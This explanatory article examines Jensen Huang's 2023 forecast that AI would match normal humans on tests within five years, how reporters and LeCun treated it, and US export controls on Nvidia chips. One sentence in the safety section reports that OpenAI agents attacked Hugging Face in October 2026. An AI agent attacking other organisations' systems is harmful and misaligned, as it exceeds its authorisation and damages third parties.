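# Jensen Huang's 2023 DealBook interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin on when AGI will arrive

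## The interview and Huang's answer on AGI

The engineer Jensen Huang co-founded the American chip company Nvidia in 1993 and led it until 12 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and board member. On 29 November 2023, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him on stage in New York and asked whether artificial general intelligence would exist in ten years. Huang said that this depended on how the term was defined. He then gave his own definition and said that AI would meet it within five years.

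Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks. Researchers and companies disagree on which tasks count and how well the AI has to do them, so a date for AGI means very little unless the person giving it also says what would count as AGI. To his credit, Huang defined the term when he gave his five-year estimate, though some headlines left the definition out.

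### The setting

Sorkin founded DealBook, the financial news service of the *New York Times*, and hosts its annual DealBook Summit, where he interviews business leaders and politicians in front of an audience. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the president of Taiwan were on the programme the same day. The fullest record of Huang's interview is a transcript of the video on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, and it is rough, with no speaker labels and "AGI" written at one point as "a gi8". But it keeps the order in which the two men spoke, which matters because some news reports changed it.

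Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An ordinary processor handles a few instructions at a time, while a GPU does thousands of small calculations at once. GPUs were first built to draw video game images, but training a large AI model requires enormous amounts of the same sort of arithmetic. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, companies that wanted to build such models rushed to buy GPUs. Nvidia's net income in its latest quarter was $9.24 billion, up from $680 million a year earlier, according to Newsio's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will be 'fairly competitive' with humans*, a repost of CNBC's report. Revenue had tripled. Huang therefore had a financial interest in what people believed about AGI, because the companies trying to build it were his customers and he could expect to sell more chips if more people believed in it.

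OpenAI was in the news at the time because its board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November and reinstated him within a week. Huang had known the organisation almost from its start. He told Sorkin that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, had heard him describe a new machine at a conference and wanted one. Huang called it the world's first AI supercomputer; it weighed 70 pounds, had 35,000 parts and sold for $250,000. Fortune (2024) dates the machine's delivery to OpenAI to August 2016 and describes it as a donation.

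Huang was careful when discussing the crisis at OpenAI. He said he was happy that its people had settled things, then added that he hoped they had. The affair reminded him of the importance of corporate governance. Nvidia had come through a lot of adversity in 30 years, he said, and if its founders hadn't set the company up properly, "who knows what would have been".

### The exchange, in order

Before AGI came up, Sorkin and Huang discussed AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that convinced Huang that computing was about to change. Its makers had shown it examples of the answers they wanted instead of writing rules for telling objects apart, and it had done better than anything computer-vision specialists had written by hand. Two of its makers, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, had since become outspoken about the dangers of AI. Sorkin asked Huang whether any part of him had looked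 at all this and thought it was dangerous.

Huang didn't say yes or no. He said that nobody twelve years earlier had expected such results, and that progress was fast. He called the models' abilities and intelligence "related, but not the same". AI, he said, was good at perception and at quick reactions, such as recognising a dog or finishing a sentence. "We can't reason yet," he added, meaning multi-step reasoning, in which a person breaks a goal into steps, lays out the possible choices as a tree and searches the branches for the path to the best answer. When Sorkin asked how far away that was, Huang replied "We'll see" and said that everybody was working on it.

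Sorkin then said that Nvidia had to place bets now on where the technology would be in five or ten years, and that people talked about AGI. He asked whether it would arrive within ten years. Huang thought it would, depending on the definition. He said that if AGI means a piece of software that can take "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and deliver results "fairly competitive" with a normal human's, AIs would achieve it within the next five years. This is the test definition of AGI, and the forecast that goes with it, the five-year remark, runs until late November 2028.

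Published versions of the quotation differ by a few words. On the recording Huang says "you're going to see, obviously, AIs" that can pass, and Business Insider India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says artificial general intelligence will be achieved* (2023) has nearly the same wording. The Taipei Times printed "you can see AIs", and Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years* (2023) has "you'll see AIs". All of them give the same definition and the same five-year timeframe, but "you can see" is weaker than what Huang said, and leaving out "obviously" makes him sound less sure.

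Sorkin then asked whether such an AI could design the chips that Nvidia was making, and Huang agreed. Sorkin also asked whether Nvidia would need the same staff to design them. Huang replied that none of Nvidia's chips were possible without AI even then. He said engineers had designed the H100, the company's leading AI chip at the time, with "a whole lot of" AIs assisting, and couldn't have fitted so many transistors on it without that help. His reply showed that AI was useful to chip designers but didn't answer the question about staff.

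On the recording, Huang made the remark about multi-step reasoning before either man had mentioned AGI, and he didn't connect the two. Business Insider India put the remark after his AGI forecast, as though it qualified that forecast, and Newsio presented it as his reason why AGI was still years away.

Huang's statements about tests and reasoning are hard to reconcile. He was sure that AI would pass the tests within five years, but he wouldn't say when it would be able to reason. Most tests that people would accept as measuring intelligence include problems with several dependent steps. If Huang had such tests in mind, his five-year forecast implies that AI would learn multi-step reasoning by 2028, which he had declined to predict a minute or so earlier. If he had easier tests in mind, an AI that couldn't reason might still have counted as AGI, and few people would accept that. The first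 reading seems more likely, given how many researchers he said were working on the problem.

### What the test definition leaves open

Huang didn't say which tests he meant, what score would be "fairly competitive", or who the normal human was. These details could determine whether a model meets his definition. For example, if typical people scored 50% on a test, specialists 90% and an AI model 60%, the model would outscore typical people but fall well short of specialists.

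| Reading of "fairly competitive" with "a normal human" | Score needed | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Equals a typical person | 50% | Yes |
| Gets at least two thirds of a specialist's score | 60% | Yes, just |
| Comes within ten points of a specialist | 80% | No |
| Equals a specialist | 90% | No |

In ordinary English, a "normal human" is a typical person, so the model in the example should probably pass. The readings that involve specialists are a stretch but plausible, because Sorkin's next question was about designing chips, which typical people can't do, and Huang went along with it.

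The choice of tests matters just as much. Suppose typical people score 50% on each of ten tests, and a model scores 60% on nine of them and 20% on the last. The model's 56% average beats the typical person's, but its score on the last test is far below theirs, which matters to anyone who cares about the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Whether the model counts as AGI depends on whether "a whole bunch of tests" means the average or every test.

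Huang also shifted from singular to plural. He defined AGI as "a piece of software" that takes many tests, then predicted "AIs" that would pass them. One program that does everything is a much bigger achievement than a collection of programs that each do one thing, and such a collection was already beginning to exist in 2023. In Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave the example of Cicero, a Meta program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy far better than the average person. Wirtschafter expected tuning AI on particular tasks to produce more successes of that kind, but did not think they would add up to AGI, which "requires the ability to reason and problem solve in a way people do".

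Other definitions in use at the time set different requirements. OpenAI, as Fox Business reported, defined AGI as systems that surpass humans "in most economically valuable tasks". This definition is about work, and it requires AI to outperform people, while Huang's required only that it keep up with them. A 2020 report by the consulting firm McKinsey listed skills that a true AGI would have to master, including sensory perception and fine motor skills. Written tests don't measure fine motor skills. An AI could therefore meet Huang's definition without meeting either of the others.

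One advantage of Huang's definition is that someone could check it by choosing the tests in advance, giving them to a sample of ordinary people, setting a passing score and running the software on the same tests. It's much harder to establish that a system surpasses humans at most of the work in an economy. But Huang didn't specify the tests, the sample or the score, so an optimist and a sceptic could look at the same results in 2028 and each claim to have been right.

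### Why a test score isn't a job

Exams work fairly well on people because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who passes a hard accounting exam can usually also read an email, remember last week's meeting and notice when a figure looks odd, so the examiner doesn't need to test for those abilities. The examiner can't assume that software has them. A model's training data may have included the exam questions or similar ones, and its developers may have tuned it for the exam. It may then score well without the other abilities that a person with the same score would usually have.

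Jobs also differ from tests in length. A test question is usually short and self-contained, while a job is a long series of steps that build on one another. Suppose a model gets any single step right 95% of the time. It scores 95% on a test of one-step questions, but on a task with 20 steps, each dependent on the one before, its chance of making no mistakes is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. (This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never catches one. A worker who checks for mistakes does better, and short questions hardly measure that skill.) Huang's remark about reasoning is relevant here because AI couldn't yet handle long chains of steps.

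Later in the interview, Sorkin asked whether all AI products would end up much the same, and Huang thought they would not. General AI models would be very good at many things, but companies would still have to tune them for work such as drug discovery or chip design. He said most of Nvidia's value lay in data and know-how inside the company, none of which was on the internet for an AI to learn. Nvidia therefore had to teach a smart AI how to design chips. By that account, a model could pass every test in Huang's definition of AGI and still not know how to do the work at Nvidia. A clever graduate would also have to learn the work, and in 2023 it was an open question whether a model would learn on the job as well as a graduate does.

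### What Huang said about safety

After the discussion of governance, Sorkin returned to the dangers of AI. He pointed out that OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit in charge of the company partly because they thought the technology was dangerous, and asked whether AI needed nonprofits. Huang replied that regulators are not for profit and that they should regulate AI.

He then compared AI to self-driving cars, factory robots and aircraft that fly and land on autopilot. He saw AI as another autonomous system, though a more sophisticated one that handles information, and thought the same first principles applied. He said engineers should design it properly, stress test it and monitor it. He also spoke of "inside-out" safety and "outside-in" safety but didn't fully explain either. Presumably the first means protections built into the machine and the second means the institutions around it,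 because he then mentioned air traffic control and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. He also named redundancy and diversity. In engineering, redundancy means having a backup that takes over when a part fails, and diversity means giving the backup a different design so that one flaw can't disable both.

This is sensible advice about machines that break down. It does less to address the worries Sutskever had raised, which Business Insider India listed in its report on the interview: cyberattacks, automated weapons and "infinitely stable dictatorships". Those are mostly fears that people will use AI that works well to do harm, which backup systems like those on an aircraft would not prevent.

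By the autumn of 2026 Huang was blunter. In September he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). He also wanted the US to move "as fast as we can", though without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* (2026). In *Jensen Huang on agents gone rogue and AI doomers*, Garfinkle (2026) reports that in October, after AI agents from OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, Huang said developers should seal such agents in secure containers. He also said the technology was "completely in our control" and that people who expected it to end civilization "really ought to stop working on it".

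## How the five-year remark was reported and disputed

A fair report of Huang's forecast had to include the condition he attached to it and his test-based definition of AGI. His remark that AI couldn't yet do multi-step reasoning mattered less, because the forecast makes sense without it, but it gave readers some idea of how far the technology had to go. Most articles published in the days after the interview included all three, though their headlines included almost none of this.

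### What the reporters kept

CNBC ran two stories on 29 November. The main one, which Newsio reposted, included the "if" in Huang's remark, the tests and the problem of reasoning. In it, CNBC compared AI with "human intelligence", which is perhaps a slightly higher bar than the normal human Huang had mentioned. CNBC wrote in the headline that AI would become "fairly competitive" with humans in five years. Leaving AGI out of the headline was sensible, but the tests were left out too, so readers couldn't tell from it what AI would be competitive at.

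The other story was about chip supply. Newsio's copy of it, *U.S. chipmakers at least a decade away from China supply chain independence*, ends by reporting that Huang said AI "which equals human intellect" will arrive within five years, with no condition, test or caveat. Huang didn't say AI would equal human intellect, which is a much bigger claim than saying it would do about as well as a normal person on some tests.

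Business Insider India wrote in its headline that AGI "will be achieved in five years", but opened the article by saying that we "may be able to see" it in that time, which made Huang sound less certain. The article covered the exchange well, including Sorkin's question about ten years, Huang's reply that the answer depended on how AGI was defined, the definition he gave, and the remark about reasoning.

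The financial news site TheStreet, whose story the Hermiston Herald carried, announced that AGI "will be here in 5 years" and printed Huang's full conditional sentence underneath. But it first gave readers the wrong definition, describing AGI as a hypothetical AI with intelligence equal to a human's, and told them that Huang expected it soon. TheStreet also overstated Huang's scepticism in one place, reporting that he thought current models "are not intelligent" when he had said that they couldn't reason yet.

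Fox Business quoted the condition and the definition but left out what Huang said about reasoning. The "caveats" in its headline came from outside experts. Bloomberg treated chips as the news, and both Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says US Will Take Years to Achieve Chip Independence* (2023) and the Taipei Times version (2023) open with American dependence on foreign chipmaking.

| Report | What the headline had on AI | "If" in the text | Test definition in the text | Huang on reasoning in the text |
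|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsio, CNBC's main story | "Fairly competitive" with humans in 5 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newsio, CNBC's chip supply story | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Business Insider India | AGI "will be achieved" in five years | Yes, as "depending on how you define it" | Yes | Yes |
| Hermiston Herald, TheStreet's story | AGI "will be here" in 5 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fox Business | An "ambitious" timeline for "competitive" AI, with caveats | Yes | Yes | No |

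Someone who saw only the headlines in Business Insider and TheStreet would have thought that Nvidia's CEO had unconditionally promised AGI by late 2028. They would have relied on their own definition of AGI, possibly a machine that could do any job. Someone who saw only Bloomberg's headline wouldn't have known that AGI came up. Lack of space doesn't excuse these headlines, since Business Insider's has 14 words, the same number as "Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will match people on tests in five years".

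### The experts in the first reports

Fox Business asked three policy analysts about the forecast. Valerie Wirtschafter, whose doubts about specialised programs like Cicero are described earlier, found recent progress impressive and the pace of development "really hard to gauge". Emily de La Bruyere of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, thought the timeline depended on what each country was prioritising. China was focusing on industrial AI and self-driving cars, which de La Bruyere considered more realistic goals than an AI that writes the great American novel.

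Nathan Picarsic, from the same think tank, gave the most specific reason for expecting delay. AI models learn from online text. As AI models produce more of that text, new models increasingly learn from the output of old ones, including their mistakes, and good training data becomes harder to find. This worry was reasonable, but it concerned only one ingredient of progress and doesn't show how long progress would take. None of the three analysts addressed whether AI would pass the kind of tests Huang had described.

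TheStreet claimed that many experts "remain unconvinced that AGI will ever be possible" and reused experts' comments from July, September and November, none of which were replies to Huang. The comments don't support the claim very well. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI researcher, had argued for dealing with AI's present harms before speculative future ones, which is a view about priorities. Emily Bender, who studies AI ethics, had called it "unscientific nonsense" to see text generators as forerunners of an AGI about to become conscious and turn on humanity. John Licato, the only one of the three to give a date, thought "something fully human level" was realistic within ten years, but warned that AI experts had been predicting this since the 1950s. Licato's definition was more demanding than Huang's, so their timelines weren't far apart.

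### LeCun's reply

The best-known reply came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. CNBC spoke to him at a tenth-anniversary event for Meta's AI research lab and published the story on 3 December; Newsio has a copy. "I know Jensen," LeCun said. "There is an AI war, and he's supplying the weapons." He added that the more people believe in AGI, the more GPUs they have to buy.

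LeCun also gave technical reasons for doubt. He called text "a very poor source of information". He said that modern language models train on text that would take a person about 20,000 years to read, yet still don't grasp that two identical things are identical whichever one is named first. He expected "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI years before human-level AI.

CNBC paraphrased LeCun as saying that current systems were "decades away" from some semblance of sentience and common sense. He made a more modest claim on LinkedIn, where he wrote that by "not any time soon" he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). He firmly rejected a five-year timeline there, but his wording is compatible with human-level AI in 2030.

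Huang's and LeCun's views became more extreme as other outlets retold them. CNBC's story on LeCun said Huang had predicted that AI would be "besting people" at many mentally demanding tasks, when he had predicted only that it would keep up with them on tests. TechSpot's *Meta AI chief doubts AI super intelligence is coming "any time soon"* said he had predicted that AI would match human intelligence. International Business Times' *Meta's AI Chief Says There's An AI War* replaced CNBC's "sentience" with the ability to feel emotions. It also said LeCun had accused Huang of "sparing no effort in a bid to cash in", when CNBC had reported only that LeCun thought Huang had much to gain.

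### Does it matter that Huang sold GPUs?

Huang did have much to gain, and LeCun was right to point it out. That interest is a reason to give Huang's word less weight and look for other evidence, but it isn't evidence that he was wrong. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% estimate that AI will meet the test definition by late 2028. If Huang were a neutral expert who would make this forecast 90% of the time when it was going to come true and 30% of the time when it wasn't, hearing it should raise the reader's estimate to about 56%. If he would make it 90% of the time either way, because the forecast helps sell chips, the estimate should stay at 30%. It should fall only if he were more likely to make the forecast when it was false, and wanting to sell chips doesn't imply that.

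It's also unclear how much the sales motive explains Huang's forecast. He volunteered that AI couldn't reason and wouldn't say when it would, which is odd for a salesman. But an undemanding definition of AGI suited Nvidia, because it made the forecast safer while still producing headlines about AGI. People who didn't sell GPUs had made similar forecasts that year. Business Insider India mentioned Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, who expected AI as powerful as the human brain within a few years, though he also had an AI business to promote.

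Like Huang, LeCun had an interest in the question. Meta had used 16,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips to train its Llama software, and a large buyer of GPUs might well prefer that others wanted fewer of them. When CNBC asked whether the industry needed more hardware suppliers, LeCun said it didn't require them, "but it would be nice". He also had a scientific stake, since he was working on alternatives to models that learn mainly from text, an area where OpenAI was ahead of Meta. If we dismissed Huang for his interests, we'd have to dismiss LeCun too, so it makes more sense to look at what each of them was predicting.

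### Whether the two men disagreed

LeCun meant something much more demanding than Huang did. In slides for a January 2024 lecture at the University of Washington, LeCun (2024) listed abilities that humans and animals have and machines lack: learning new tasks very quickly, understanding how the world works, reasoning, and planning. He told TIME soon afterwards that most human knowledge isn't expressed in text and comes from experience of the world, much of it in the first year of life. An excerpt of that interview on OODA Loop adds working memory to the list. He also disliked the term AGI because he didn't think human intelligence was general.

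An AI could match a normal person on many written tests without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does. By these definitions, Huang's "within five years" and LeCun's "clearly not in the next 5 years" could both be right.

A paper LeCun co-wrote is evidence against this reconciliation. On 23 November 2023, six days before Huang's interview, he and five co-authors released a set of test questions for AI assistants. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) states that the arrival of AGI "hinges on" a system being about as robust as the average human on such questions. This is very close to Huang's definition, which also relies on tests and a comparison with a normal human.

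GAIA has 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps. For one of them, the AI has to find a particular clinical trial on the US National Institutes of Health website and read off how many people enrolled. Human respondents got 92% of the questions right. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 15% with plugins, which let it use outside tools. It never got above 30% on the easiest questions, most of which take no more than five steps, and it scored zero on the hardest, which can require a long series of actions. These results fit what Huang said about multi-step reasoning. Models improved quickly on GAIA afterwards. The best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used the 165 public questions, was 64.8%.

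Mialon and colleagues also cited results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, against 34.5% for people without specialist knowledge and an estimated 89.8% for experts. When Huang gave his forecast, AI was already far ahead of an ordinary person on MMLU but far behind on GAIA. His prediction had largely come true already if "a whole bunch of tests" meant exams like MMLU, but it was a real forecast, open to reasonable doubt, if the phrase included tests like GAIA.

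LeCun would probably have doubted it, given his low opinion of training on text. But "hinges on" may mean only that passing such a test is one requirement for AGI, so the two didn't strictly contradict each other. They seem to have disagreed mainly about whether the language models that Nvidia's customers were building could lead to human-level AI. LeCun thought they couldn't, and Fortune (2026) reported that he still thought so in January 2026.

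### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader survey of opinion from the month before the interview. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those the invitation reached. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition is met once this is feasible, even if nobody has adopted the machines.

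This question had 1,714 respondents. The survey team fitted a curve to each respondent's estimates of how likely such machines were by various dates, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. It reached 10% in 2027.

The researchers' 2047 forecast was for machines that beat every worker at every task for less money, while Huang's 2028 forecast was for software that keeps up with a normal person on tests. The gap between the dates therefore doesn't mean that researchers thought he was off by two decades. If researchers gave the harder achievement a one-in-ten chance by 2027, many of them would presumably have given Huang's version a much better chance by 2028, though this is a guess because nobody asked them.

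The dates also depended heavily on how the team asked the question. People given fixed dates and asked for probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, while people given fixed probabilities and asked for dates put it 17 years away. Another group was asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The two questions seem nearly the same, but this group's average reached 50% only in 2116, almost 70 years later. Grace and colleagues couldn't fully explain the gap. They also cautioned that AI experts aren't necessarily experts in forecasting.

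## Chips, competition and export controls

People who forecast AI progress assume that developers can get enough GPUs. Much of Huang's interview was about who could make these chips and who could buy them, subjects he knew far better than most forecasters.

### How far the US was from making its own chips

"We are somewhere between a decade and two decades away from supply chain independence," Huang said. He explained that Nvidia's products use parts from all over the world. A blogger's summary of the recording, dasarpai's *Interview with Jensen Huang @ NVIDIA at Dealbook Event 2023*, puts the number of components at 35,000.

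That sentence doesn't specify independence from whom, and reporters interpreted it differently. CNBC, in the story that Newsio reposted, wrote that he meant independence from China. Bloomberg, whose story the Taipei Times printed, wrote that he meant independence from overseas chipmaking in general, including Taiwan's. If the US bought nothing from China but still got its best chips from Taiwan, it would be independent only in CNBC's sense. asiae.co.kr's *US Semiconductor Supply Chain Independence from China* repeated CNBC's version, and Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Nvidia CEO predicting a long journey for US chip independence* (2023) used both versions in consecutive paragraphs.

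Bloomberg's interpretation is more plausible. It fits the reason Huang gave, and CNBC itself quoted him talking about "total independence", an odd phrase for excluding one country.

On that reading, his estimate runs from late 2033 to late 2043, so it's too early to tell whether he was right. But some of the work has moved to the US. Nvidia designs its chips in the US, and the Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mostly from South Korea. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and other factories build the units into servers.

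TSMC's plant in Arizona began volume production in late 2024. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made there for Blackwell, then Nvidia's leading generation of AI chips. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor was building a large packaging plant in Arizona and planned to start production in 2028. By November 2026 Nvidia was shipping its next system, Vera Rubin, whose chips need a newer TSMC process that the Arizona plant wasn't due to offer until 2027.

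The US government still plans for reliance on foreign chip factories. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an export control rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires companies to certify that chips made for China won't take "global foundry capacity" away from American customers. The US would have much less need for that promise if it made all its own advanced chips.

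Huang's estimate looks reasonable, and perhaps optimistic. To be independent by 2033, the US would have to add packaging, memory and TSMC's newest processes within seven years. It would also need a domestic replacement for ASML's machines, which no American company is close to making.

### How the export controls worked

The US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. The new restrictions took effect on 17 November 2023, twelve days before the interview.

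Both rules use a measure of computing power now called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it both had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included the second condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia got round the rule by slowing the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second, without reducing their computing power, and selling them in China as the A800 and H800.

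The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the link speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. The rule also set lower limits for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area, so that designers couldn't avoid the controls by splitting one big chip into several small ones. The bureau reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refused them.

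| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed, gigabytes a second | Over the October 2022 limits? | Over the October 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

Huang told Sorkin that Nvidia would have to design new chips that met the rules and would then "go back to China", as the Taipei Times reported. The H20, which wasn't on sale yet, was the kind of chip he had in mind. He also said that national security and national competitiveness mattered, which is in some tension with his plan. If the government wanted to limit China's computing power, a seller that designed each new chip to sit just under the limit was obeying the law while working against its purpose. But the government chose the limit, and presumably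 it expected companies to sell chips that fell below it.

### Going back to China, and being shut out again

Huang's plan worked for a while. Nvidia sold the H20 in China in 2024, and its annual report for the year to January 2025 lists $17.1 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, up from $10.3 billion the year before.

The rules then changed direction every few months. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule that tied access to the best chips and models to security conditions around the world (*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). In April the Trump administration started requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In May the administration dropped the Biden rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. In July it said it would grant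 H20 licences after all, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. By then Chinese officials were urging companies not to buy the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved customers in China. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect with the January 2026 rule, which replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 exceeds both limits. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 limit.

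Under the rule, a seller's shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what it ships to customers in the US, so one that ships a million H200s to US customers could ship at most 500,000 to China. An independent American laboratory has to test samples in the US before export, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

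That easing applied to sales from the US to users in China, while Chinese companies operating elsewhere faced stricter rules. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a top Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in somebody else's data centre abroad, a gap TechSpot describes in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

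The Commerce Department moved to close that gap on 16 November 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

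Huang had resigned on 12 November, during a US investigation that covered his business ties to an associate suspected of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). Johnson cites reports that the associate helped broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed for chips, some of which may have gone to China. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), saw the new rule as a sign that the affair was influencing policy. It also called the rule "long-awaited", so the affair probably affected the timing more than the content.

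Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter that ends in January 2027 and assumes no data centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This is a planning assumption, and a few sales could still happen. Three years earlier, Huang had said Nvidia would go back to China.

Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about seven times its profit in the quarter before the DealBook interview.

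### Competition among AI companies

Sorkin also tried to get Huang to rank the companies building AI, and Huang refused. Nearly all of them were his customers, so he had little to gain by answering. He expected their competition to produce off-the-shelf AI tools that firms in other industries would adapt to their own work. This fits his view that a general model would still have to learn how Nvidia designs chips.

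### Did the controls create Chinese rivals?

Huang warned that the export rules could have unintended consequences and said that as many as 50 companies in China were working on technology to compete with Nvidia's. He didn't name them, so it is unclear how many were start-ups with only a design and how many were established Chinese technology companies like Huawei, which had surprised Washington that year with an advanced Chinese-made phone processor.

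CNBC reported, without quoting Huang, that he put Nvidia a decade ahead of its Chinese competitors, referring specifically to Huawei. In dasarpai's summary of the recording, Huang calls Huawei's new chip an iterative advance, but the summary doesn't mention a ten-year lead. A summary that short could easily have missed it, so CNBC may be right, but the figure is too weakly supported to treat as Huang's considered estimate. If he did say it, he sounded much less confident two years later. In Rev's *Nvidia CEO Fireside Chat*, the host, John Hamre, reminds Huang that he had recently said China was winning the AI race.

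Huang argues, roughly, that Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips will buy Chinese ones, which will fund better Chinese chips and lead the companies' programmers to learn to write for them. Fortune (2024) reported that he had warned of this before and had named Huawei as a potential rival. The part about programmers matters most because developers write GPU programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving a large body of code to another company's chips is slow and expensive. A customer who has paid to switch may not come back when the rules change. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Jensen Huang*, introduced by The Transcript Desk), Huang treated this software ecosystem as Nvidia's real protection against competitors.

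Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported in 2025 that Huang said Nvidia had lost almost half of its market share in China because of US export controls. He also pointed out that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had achieved world-class results with limited hardware, and said Chinese researchers could adapt to whatever they had. Before the US government tightened the rules in 2023, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's fear that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared concerns about putting American companies at a disadvantage and would keep the controls focused, which didn't really answer the constituent's concern.

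The controls gave Chinese chipmakers more customers, but it is too strong to say that the controls created these rivals. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, four years before the October 2022 rule. The Chinese government had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips for even longer, and would have supported Chinese chipmakers anyway.

The best argument for the controls is that they limit China's computing power in the meantime, even if China will eventually build its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. A delay of a few years is valuable if those are the dangerous years. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts.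 Huang's argument is strongest if Chinese factories can meet the demand that Nvidia leaves behind, and these controls make that harder.

In 2025 they couldn't meet it. Huawei's Ascend 910C did about 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly three quarters as many as Nvidia's three-year-old H100. Low output was the bigger problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Going by raw speed, that equals about 150,000 H100s.

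Smuggling and other leaks may have supplied more than that. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would equal about a million H100s. The comparison with Kessler's figure is rough because the estimate covers a longer period and newer chips use more power. But it suggests that the controls leaked badly and that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips even when Huawei's were legal and easier to get.

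Huang and the defenders of the controls were partly arguing about different periods. He was worried about who would dominate the chip market in the long run, while they were worried about the next few years. It may take until the 2030s to find out whether he was right. Huang's own forecast that AI would match a normal person on tests by 2028 supports their case, because it implies that the years when China would be short of chips would be unusually important.

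## What became of the forecast

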